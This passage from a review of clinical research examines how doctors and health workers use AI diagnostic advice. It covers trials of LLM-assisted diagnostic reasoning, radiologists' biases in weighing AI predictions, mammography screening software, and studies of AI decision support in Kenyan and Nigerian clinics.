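*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. People whose explanations included examples adopted more correct advice than those who saw only which features of the case had influenced the AI. But they were less likely than people who saw no explanation to keep a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong.

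Designers can also use "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, for example by requiring a first answer. Raees and Papangelis list it, along with second opinions, among the methods that improved reliance. But in the image experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, requiring a first answer made people's decisions less accurate, because they became worse at choosing which advice to follow. This happened even though the requirement brought the rate at which they followed the AI closer to the AI's accuracy of 59.1%.

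The evidence on showing the AI's confidence is also mixed. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites studies suggesting that it may help people adjust their reliance, but Raees and Papangelis list showing uncertainty among the methods with no effect. An AI's confidence can also be a poor guide to its errors, as the tests by Xu and colleagues showed.

### The legal risk of disagreeing

In most experiments, participants' only reason to agree with an AI is that it might be right. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, paid 12 cents for each correct answer, whether or not it matched the advice. A doctor may have another reason to agree, because a doctor who overrides an AI may have to defend the decision in court.

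Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes experiments by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with mock juries. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. When a radiologist missed a lung cancer that an AI had flagged, 78.7% did. In both cases, fewer jurors sided with the patient when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Telling jurors how often the AI made errors also reduced the share who ruled against the radiologist.

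These were simulated trials, and there are few real precedents. But if doctors expect juries to behave this way, they have a reason to accept even flags that they think are false. A radiologist may lose a lawsuit for dismissing a true alarm but gains no legal protection from correctly dismissing a false one. Bernstein warns that doctors may order unnecessary scans and examinations to protect themselves. Researchers studying over-reliance at work would see no difference between a doctor who accepted a false flag for this reason and one who failed to notice the AI's mistake, although better explanations or training in spotting errors would do little to change the behaviour of a doctor worried about lawsuits.

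## Do doctors reason better with AI on test cases?

Doctors who can consult a language model usually score higher on written test cases than doctors who can't, but they seldom outscore the model alone. The gain ranges from about 2 percentage points among US physicians in one trial to 45 among German medical students in another. Some of that variation comes from how researchers set up the comparison and what they scored.

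### The main trials

Goh and colleagues ran their trial in late 2023, when 28% of the participating physicians had never used a chatbot or had used one only once. The physicians given GPT-4 had no training in writing prompts and could use it as much or as little as they liked. They scored barely higher than physicians without it.

The same team also tested management decisions, such as which test to order or whether to treat, in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). Physicians received each case in stages, as they would with a real patient, and answered questions that often had several reasonable answers. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher after statistical adjustment and spent about two minutes longer per case.

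In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case. The AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed, and criticized each diagnosis. Some clinicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

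In Pakistan, the researchers who ran the planted-error trial also tested accurate help from GPT-4o, a later model. All the physicians had first completed at least ten hours of training in using the chatbot and checking its answers, according to the trial's registration (Akhtar, 2025, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*). LUMS, the Lahore university behind the trial, reports an average reasoning score of 71% with GPT-4o and 43% without it.

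Three more trials appeared in 2026:

- Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, showed doctors, most of them kidney specialists, ready-made suggestions from GPT-5.
- Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, had students diagnose three cases alone and then again after entering each case into GPT-4o with a standard prompt. A separate group worked without AI.
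- Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had family physicians talk to simulated patients while an assistant built on GPT-4o displayed possible diagnoses. The assistant's maker, Medsys AI, is among the authors' affiliations.

| Trial | Participants | Measure | Unassisted | Assisted | AI alone |
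|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 physicians | Reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management trial | 92 physicians | Management score | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 clinicians | Reasoning score | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 90% |
| LUMS | 58 physicians | Reasoning score | 43% | 71% | – |
| Roemer and colleagues | 68 students | Correct first choice | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% |
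| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 physicians | Correct diagnosis in top three | 62.3% | 74.6% | No clear difference from assisted |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97 doctors | Correct diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials in the table used different cases and measures, so a score of 43% in one can't be compared with 57% in another. Everett and colleagues report a score of 90% for AI alone in their abstract but 87% in their results. Neither figure differs significantly from the assisted scores.

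*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, says Goh and colleagues' trial is the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, and concludes that AI has not improved it. The later trials contradict both statements. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial with 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, also found a significant improvement with GPT-4o.

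### When students beat the AI

The rheumatology trial is the only one in the table in which assisted people clearly outscored the AI, though by only six answers out of 102. The difference came entirely from one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, for whom GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which begins in childhood.

| Correct first choices | Students before AI | Students after AI | GPT-4o |
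|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis case | 25 of 34 | 18 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| Other two cases combined | – | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |

Students did better than GPT-4o on the arthritis case because many of them kept a diagnosis they had already reached. But its advice made them worse on that case than they had been alone. Two students asked GPT-4o about the age limit for the juvenile disease and then kept their correct answer. On the other two cases, students would have done better by copying GPT-4o. The overall result meets the definition of complementarity, but three cases are weak evidence of whether students would beat the model on new ones.

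### Why the gains differ

Part of the difference comes from what the unassisted groups could use. Roemer and colleagues allowed web searches, as did Goh and colleagues. Doctors without AI in the nephrology trial and the simulated consultations had no such resources, which may have inflated the gains in those two trials. This can't be the whole explanation, because students with AI did much better than classmates who could search the web.

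Goh et al. and Everett et al. used the same 19-point scale, which gives 12 points for listing findings for and against three possible diagnoses and only 2 for the final diagnosis. A model that writes thorough lists will do well, so the model's 92% score does not mean that it named the right disease in 92% of cases.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, an early version of the management trial's paper, that physicians with GPT-4 might have scored better simply by writing more. In the published version, they adjusted for the length of answers, which cut the gain from 6.5 points to 3.7, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.7. The smaller figure may understate the benefit, since a physician whom the AI reminds of an overlooked risk will naturally write a longer answer. The scoring also took no marks off for wrong answers, but graders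 separately judged how harmful each response could be. They rated 7.7% of assisted responses and 7.5% of unassisted ones as potentially causing severe harm.

Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians gained little because they didn't know how to prompt GPT-4, whereas the researchers had refined the prompt they used to test the model alone. The available evidence gives this idea little support. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of physicians' chat logs. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, while others copied parts of it, wrote their own summaries or typed short searches. No approach was associated with higher scores. This finding is only correlational, and physicians may have chosen different approaches for different cases.

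Training is another plausible explanation, but the trials didn't test it. The Pakistani physicians gained 28 points with GPT-4o, but every participant had taken a course, so the trial measured the effect of GPT-4o on trained physicians, not the effect of training. The German students gained more with only a standard prompt and instructions to enter the full case.

It may also matter whether doctors are given the AI's answer or have to seek it. Doctors in the nephrology trial saw GPT-5's answer without having to ask for it, but the right answer often failed to persuade them. They corrected only 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had the right one. Wrong suggestions led them to change just one of 69 initially right answers to a wrong one. In the management trial, physicians had to seek the advice and still matched GPT-4 alone. None of these trials randomly assigned some doctors to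 receive the answer and others to ask for it.

### Does a collaborative interface help?

Everett and colleagues credit their gains to the design of the interface. They have good reason to, because they used the same six cases and the same scale as Goh and colleagues. Unassisted scores were almost identical in the two trials (74% and 75%), and so were the median scores of the AI alone (92% and 89.5%), but assisted scores were higher in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

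But the comparison is between trials run a year apart. In the later trial, 39% of participants used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier one. A facilitator in the later trial also showed participants how to enter the cases. No group in that trial used an ordinary chatbot, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the new design.

According to an early version of the paper, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *From Tool to Teammate*, the 75% comes from the first answers of clinicians who would see the AI's opinion afterwards. The same clinicians reached 82% with AI, but that gain includes any benefit from a second look. The 85% comes from a different group, so comparing it with the 75% is fairer. However, clinicians who expect help may put less effort into their first answers, which would lower the 75%.

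The nephrology trial gives some reason to suspect this. Doctors who were about to see GPT-5's suggestion gave correct first answers 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors who would never see it. Chance may account for some of the gap. After seeing the suggestion, the assisted doctors scored 32 points higher than on their first answers, but only 20 points higher than the separate group.

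Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if the AI or the clinician gives an opinion first. Overall scores were 3 points higher when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

One reason may be that the AI's second opinion was not independent. Clinicians in the AI-second group pasted in their own answers along with the case, though the AI was instructed to complete its analysis before considering them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen the clinician's answers. A doctor who wants an independent opinion should probably withhold their own diagnoses until the AI has answered.

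### A direct test of explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly varied how the AI's diagnosis was explained. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

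| What radiologists saw | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% (first choice) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw the list of five, but about as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone. Doctors often write such lists themselves, and the list may have discouraged the radiologists from looking beyond it.

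Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, and it got one more case right than when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when they included only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, though this left fewer cases. The experiment shows that the format of advice can matter, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from understanding the reasoning and how much came from better advice.

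### How radiologists combine their judgement with the AI's

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz studied what goes wrong when experts combine their own opinion with an AI's. They asked 180 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. The AI was an image-reading program that gave a probability for each of several conditions.

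The experiment had four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The AI had not used the clinical history, so only the radiologist could add that information. A panel of expert radiologists supplied the reference standard.

Participants also answered in probabilities. Recording only "ill" or "well" might miss a considerable change of mind, such as a radiologist moving from 20% to 45%. Participants separately said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up, so the researchers could distinguish a poor estimate from a poor decision based on a good estimate.

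The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but access to its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while access to clinical history did. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a probability near 0% or 100%, but less accurate when its prediction was uncertain.

To explain this, the researchers compared the radiologists' assisted probabilities with those of an ideal user who had the same information. They inferred that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, a bias they call automation neglect. They also inferred that radiologists made the double counting error described earlier, treating the prediction and their own reading as independent although both came from the same X-ray.

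An invented example shows how the two biases interact. One patient in ten has a certain condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist's reading multiplies the odds by six, to 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40%. The AI also gives 40%. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, the odds should be multiplied by six again, to 4 to 1, but if it comes from the same shadow the radiologist saw, the odds should stay at 2 to 3. The radiologist in the table assumes that the evidence is new but gives it only half its weight, and so multiplies the odds by the square root of six (about 2.4).

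| Radiologist and AI each give | Correct answer if the evidence is the same | Correct answer if the evidence is independent | Radiologist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 80% | 62% |
| 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

In the top row, the radiologist is far too confident if the evidence overlaps and not confident enough if it doesn't. In the bottom row, the same habits barely matter because all the possible answers are close to zero. In this way, uncertain predictions can do more damage than confident ones.

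It also shows why correcting only one bias might not help. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would move the 62% towards 80%, which would make the estimate worse if the radiologist and the AI had both seen the same shadow. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training or design can correct the biases, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

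In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues, a team that included all four researchers, used data on 140 radiologists from the same project to study who benefits from AI. The effect of AI varied widely among radiologists, but experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict it. Less accurate radiologists did not consistently gain more. The AI's errors influenced the effect more strongly than these traits did. A hospital therefore can't assume that it will get most of the benefit by giving the program only to its junior staff.

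Other studies seem to contradict this. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases, and the differences between experience levels were no longer statistically significant once the physicians had seen the AI's suggestions. With only seven physicians at each level, however, the study could easily have missed differences that remained. In the simulated consultations, the physicians who were least accurate without AI also appeared to gain the most from it. But the researchers identified these physicians from the same results they used to calculate the gain, so anyone who had an unlucky run of unassisted cases would look weak and then seem to improve with AI, even if it didn't help.

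### What test cases leave out

In a written case, clinicians have already selected the information. In a clinic, a doctor who doesn't ask about recent travel may never learn of a trip that points to malaria, and an AI that sees only the doctor's notes won't have that information either. The simulated consultations come closer to practice because physicians had to ask questions and request examinations, but a language model played the patient, and physicians couldn't order laboratory tests or scans.

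The mix of cases is also unlike a doctor's week. Researchers tend to choose hard cases, since everyone gets easy ones right. Cusacovich and colleagues estimated the effect of their assistant separately for four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty of case | Change in accuracy with AI, in points | Share of cases in an invented clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | +43.9 | 5% |
| Second hardest | +31.1 | 10% |
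| Second easiest | +0.6 | 25% |
| Easiest | −7.7 | 60% |

In the invented clinic, the average gain would be less than 1 point, compared with 12.3 points in the trial. The estimates for each difficulty level are rough. They also have the same problem as the physician rankings, because the researchers defined difficulty by how often unassisted physicians failed, which exaggerates the contrast between hard and easy cases. Even so, we can't apply a gain measured on selected cases to a clinic without knowing how common such cases are there.

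Time is also scarcer in a clinic. The two extra minutes per case in the management trial would add up to 40 minutes over a day with 20 appointments. A hurried doctor might not use the AI, or might use it without checking its advice.

Finally, a wrong answer on a test case has no consequences for patients or doctors. Listing an unlikely cancer may earn a physician a mark for thoroughness on a test, but in practice it may lead to a biopsy. Doctors may check advice more carefully when a patient could be hurt, or accept it more readily when they fear being blamed. Only trials with real patients can show which tendency is stronger.

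### Old models in new papers

Journals publish these trials long after newer models have come out. Everett and colleagues tested a system based on GPT-4, finished enrolling clinicians in January 2025, and published in 2026. The study of simulated consultations ran in April and May 2025 and was published in September 2026. The nephrology trial used GPT-5, the newest model in the group, but newer models have since overtaken it.

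The delay matters most for results about the AI itself. Its accuracy when working alone, how often its advice is wrong and the kinds of mistake it makes are specific to the model tested, as is any finding that people outperform it. The German students would not have outscored a model that recognised rheumatoid arthritis in a 20-year-old. Spitzer and colleagues' result may also change, since newer models that already reason through a case before answering may gain less from being told to do so.

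Results about how people respond to advice may last longer. The nephrology trial allows a rough calculation. Doctors there were right 25.4% of the time before seeing GPT-5's suggestion, and adopted correct suggestions in 47.8% of the cases where they needed them. If they had treated a perfect AI in the same way, their accuracy would have been:

25.4% + (74.6% × 47.8%) ≈ 61%

The doctors reached 57.5% with GPT-5, so a model that never made a mistake would have added less than 4 points. Most of the possible improvement depended on the doctors accepting more of the correct advice. They may do so as models become more reliable and familiar, but a test of the model alone cannot measure that change.

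## Do patients fare better when clinicians have AI advice?

In real clinics, AI advice has helped clinicians find more cancers and write treatment plans that experts rate higher. The evidence that patients are healthier as a result is much weaker, partly because serious harm is rare and can take years to appear.

### An early disappointment in breast screening

Computer-aided detection is software that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998, after promising results on selected mammograms. In 2001, US radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients. The software cost more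 than $400 million a year, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* shows how a set of selected mammograms can make detection software look good. Nineteen radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer had been missed at that screening. The radiologists flagged the cancer in 42.1% of readings of those 31 mammograms with the software and 32.2% without it. They also raised false alarms in 23.9% of readings of the other mammograms with the software and 16.9% without it.

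The software added 58 correct flags and 118 false alarms, or about two false alarms for each correct flag. But a quarter of the women in the set had cancer, compared with about five in 1,000 in ordinary screening. If the software raised the share of cancers flagged and the share of cancer-free women flagged by the same amounts there, screening 2,000 women would find about one extra cancer and cause about 140 extra false alarms.

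Studies of routine use found no clear benefit. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 US mammography facilities introduced computer-aided detection software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that could be due to chance, and the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

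Radiologists in those years were still learning to use the software, and many were reading film. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009:

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. They may have paid less attention to areas the software had not marked, which would be an omission error of the kind described earlier. The researchers advise caution about the difference in sensitivity because it comes from a subgroup. Neither study assigned the software at random, so differences between facilities or patients could have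 hidden a benefit.

Lehman and colleagues estimate that the software could help find at most one extra cancer per 1,000 women, while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist has to dismiss nearly all the marks to avoid unnecessary biopsies, and could easily dismiss the useful one too.

### More cancers found with less reading

MASAI, a Swedish trial, has since tested modern AI in breast screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the system marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. In earlier results from the trial, screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

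Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some grow too slowly to ever cause illness. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. If AI helps radiologists catch dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, a difference of about 11 women in a trial of this size. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

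The study was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. The margin was 20%, so the trial succeeded narrowly. The result is still useful to a health service short of radiologists, because the AI group needed much less reading.

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones, so the increase alone doesn't show that patients benefited. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Unless the difference is due to chance, most of the other 65 would have been found in a later screening round or would never have caused symptoms. If AI is mainly finding cancers early, the next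 round of screening should find fewer in the AI group.

The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38, compared with 48). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers report them only as descriptive results.

MASAI tested a whole screening procedure, so it can't show how much the AI's advice contributed. The AI's marks on the mammograms may have helped radiologists notice cancers, or radiologists may have looked harder at mammograms that the AI had selected for two readers. A third group, in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's marks, would help separate these effects.

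### Two studies of the same tool in Kenya

Two studies at Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, came closer to isolating the effect of advice. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has about three years of medical training and handles most problems without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians make the final decision. Those in the comparison groups used the same record system without the signals.

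*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the introduction of an AI tool that advises clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) then reported a larger test of the tool's effect on patients' health.

| | 2025 quality-improvement study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
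| Dates of visits | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 103 clinical officers, 16 clinics |
| Who got the tool | A random half of clinicians in each clinic | A random half of clinical officers |
| Version | AI Consult 2, which Penda adjusted during the first month | AI Consult 2.0 |
| Encouragement to use it | Coaching and feedback after the first month | No added incentives |
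| Funding | OpenAI, which also helped with the analysis | Gates Foundation |
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians identified in visit records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result (95% interval) | 16% fewer diagnostic errors (7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) | Odds of failure 23% lower after adjustment (45% lower to 8% higher) |

OpenAI also gave Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool, and two people who worked on both studies hold stock options in Penda.

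In the first study, 108 physicians graded a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The published reductions imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These figures are from the main study period, when Penda coached clinicians and told them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance.

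Two physicians who graded the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Random disagreement would usually make a real difference harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have created the result. A greater concern is that the graders saw only the written record. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long for clinicians with the tool and 490 for those without it. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors in history-taking and examination. A clinician who asks the right questions but does not write down the answers looks careless to a grader, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more could reduce the number of errors graders find without changing care.

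### More failures, but lower odds

The 2026 trial measured treatment failure, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

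Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* called this a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more failures.

The adjustment can reverse the direction of the result because the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the comparison group's. Suppose AI reduces failures from 4% to 3% at one clinic and from 1% to 0.5% at another. If 800 of 1,000 AI patients visit the first clinic and 800 of 1,000 comparison patients visit the second, the overall failure rate is 2.5% with AI and 1.6% without. Comparing patients within each clinic shows the benefit.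 In the trial, estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, though each was very uncertain.

The adjusted result is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more, so there may be a modest benefit or none.

### No benefit, rare events or the wrong outcome?

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of recorded treatment failures, from 2% of patients to 1%. That was a very large effect to expect when so few patients had a recorded failure. Detecting a smaller fall, of five failures per 1,000 patients, would take about 32,000 patients by the sample-size formula given earlier, with the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

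The graded errors also suggest that any benefit would be small. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits in the first study, but only about one patient in 50 had a treatment failure in the second, so most of those errors evidently cause no failure within two weeks. If an error tripled a patient's risk of failure, reducing the share of visits with errors from 57% to 49% would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.85%. A trial would need about 400,000 patients to detect that change. On that assumption, a 13% reduction in treatment errors is compatible with no visible change in recovery.

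Two weeks may also be too short to detect some benefits. Treating high blood pressure can prevent a stroke years later, but it rarely changes how a patient feels within 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who used the tool, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow warning about his heart rate led Njeri to listen to his heart and refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. A trial's average could barely change because of one such case, even if it mattered enormously to the family.

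Short follow-up does not seem to be the whole explanation, because even a short trial should have found better decisions about long-term conditions, and this one did not. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the panel rated the AI group's notes more highly, with the odds of a better rating about 1.7 times as high for both diagnoses and treatment plans. But the researchers found no sign of this improvement in the specific decisions they checked. Clinicians with AI diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults checked, compared with 5.5% in the other group. Among patients with a fever, 42% of the AI group and 46% of the comparison group received correct antibiotic treatment, which could mean no antibiotics. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the fever comparison included only 315 patients.

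Patients' own reports can be misleading too. In the first study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better after about a week. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients had answered. Korom and colleagues also found that 7.9% of patients whom graders judged to have received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may want an antibiotic they don't need and leave satisfied when they get it. A tool that discouraged such prescriptions could improve care while making patients less satisfied.

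Clinicians may also have used the advice too little. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' choice of whether to follow it was unjustified 71.6% of the time. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it may have resembled the first month of the earlier study more than the coaching period.

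Spillover may also have narrowed the difference between the groups. Clinicians shared clinics and could exchange ideas, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge. The trial began only four days after the first study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group may have just spent 11 weeks using AI Consult.

The trial's results make it unlikely that the tool halves treatment failure, but they cannot distinguish a small benefit from none. They give some reassurance about safety, because the panel attributed none of the 27 hospital admissions or six deaths to the tool. The tool may also save more than it costs. It cost about 4 cents per patient, and the AI group spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

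### Three ways to grade the same care plan

Both Kenyan studies had experts judge the quality of written notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judgements match those of a doctor who has examined the patient.

At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, read comments on it from a language model and revised it. A physician at the clinic examined the patient separately and provided the treatment, so the AI could not affect anyone's health. The physician later graded both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Academic physicians graded the written plans for 59 patients.

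| Yardstick | Measure | Before AI comments | After AI comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians | Plans with any error | 64% | 63% |
| Laboratory tests | Wrong treatment decisions for the three conditions | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Academic physicians, 59 patients | Plans with any error | 63% | 48% |
| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | Plans with any error | 93% | 90% |

Only the academic physicians showed a statistically significant improvement on these measures. A second look alone could have improved the revised plan, which makes the lack of improvement on the other measures more striking.

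The AI often prompted the wrong tests, judging by both the on-site physicians' assessments and the laboratory results. According to the physicians, the number of tests unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. After reading the AI's comments, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and only one of each was positive. For anaemia, that is a rate of 3.7%, compared with about 11% when the researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms more broadly. The AI did better on malaria, where its comments led health workers to drop 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. The physicians also found a small improvement in prescribing, with the share of plans missing a medicine falling from 38.3% to 35.8%.

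The two groups of physicians disagreed most about which version was safer. For the 59 patients, the academic physicians judged the revised plan less harmful in 38% of comparisons and the original in 13%. The on-site physicians judged the revised plan less harmful in 34% and the original in 41%. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physicians considered the original plan especially harmful or saw a large change between the versions, so the percentages do not apply to patients in general. With so few patients, chance may also explain some of the disagreement.

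A manual review traced much of it to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI often prompted health workers to do more for these patients, which the academic physicians valued more than the on-site physicians did. The academic physicians may have better understood the long-term risks, or the on-site physicians may have known from talking to the patients that more aggressive treatment would not work. Abaluck and colleagues cannot tell which group was right, and the laboratory tests don't help because they were for three other conditions.

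The health workers reported that the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But they were poor at choosing among its suggestions, following 37% of those that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away.

These findings are a reason for caution about the graded errors in Kenya, where the reviewers also worked from written records. The Kenyan improvements may still be real, because the tools, the clinicians and their training were different. A similar study at Penda could have a second clinician examine a random sample of patients and grade the first clinician's decisions.

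### Time saved on paper and in the clinic

AI advice could also help patients indirectly, by giving clinicians time to see more of them. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reported that certified diagnostic software saved doctors time without making them more accurate. The trial, called ALLIANCE, used written test cases rather than patients.

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes how 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three published cases of rare diseases. Half could use Prof. Valmed, a language model approved for medical use in the European Union, and the rest used their normal resources. Physicians with the software took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others. Their first diagnosis was correct 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the others. The software alone was also right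 33.3% of the time, so its advice could do little to improve accuracy. Physicians who used it nevertheless reported an average confidence of 57%.

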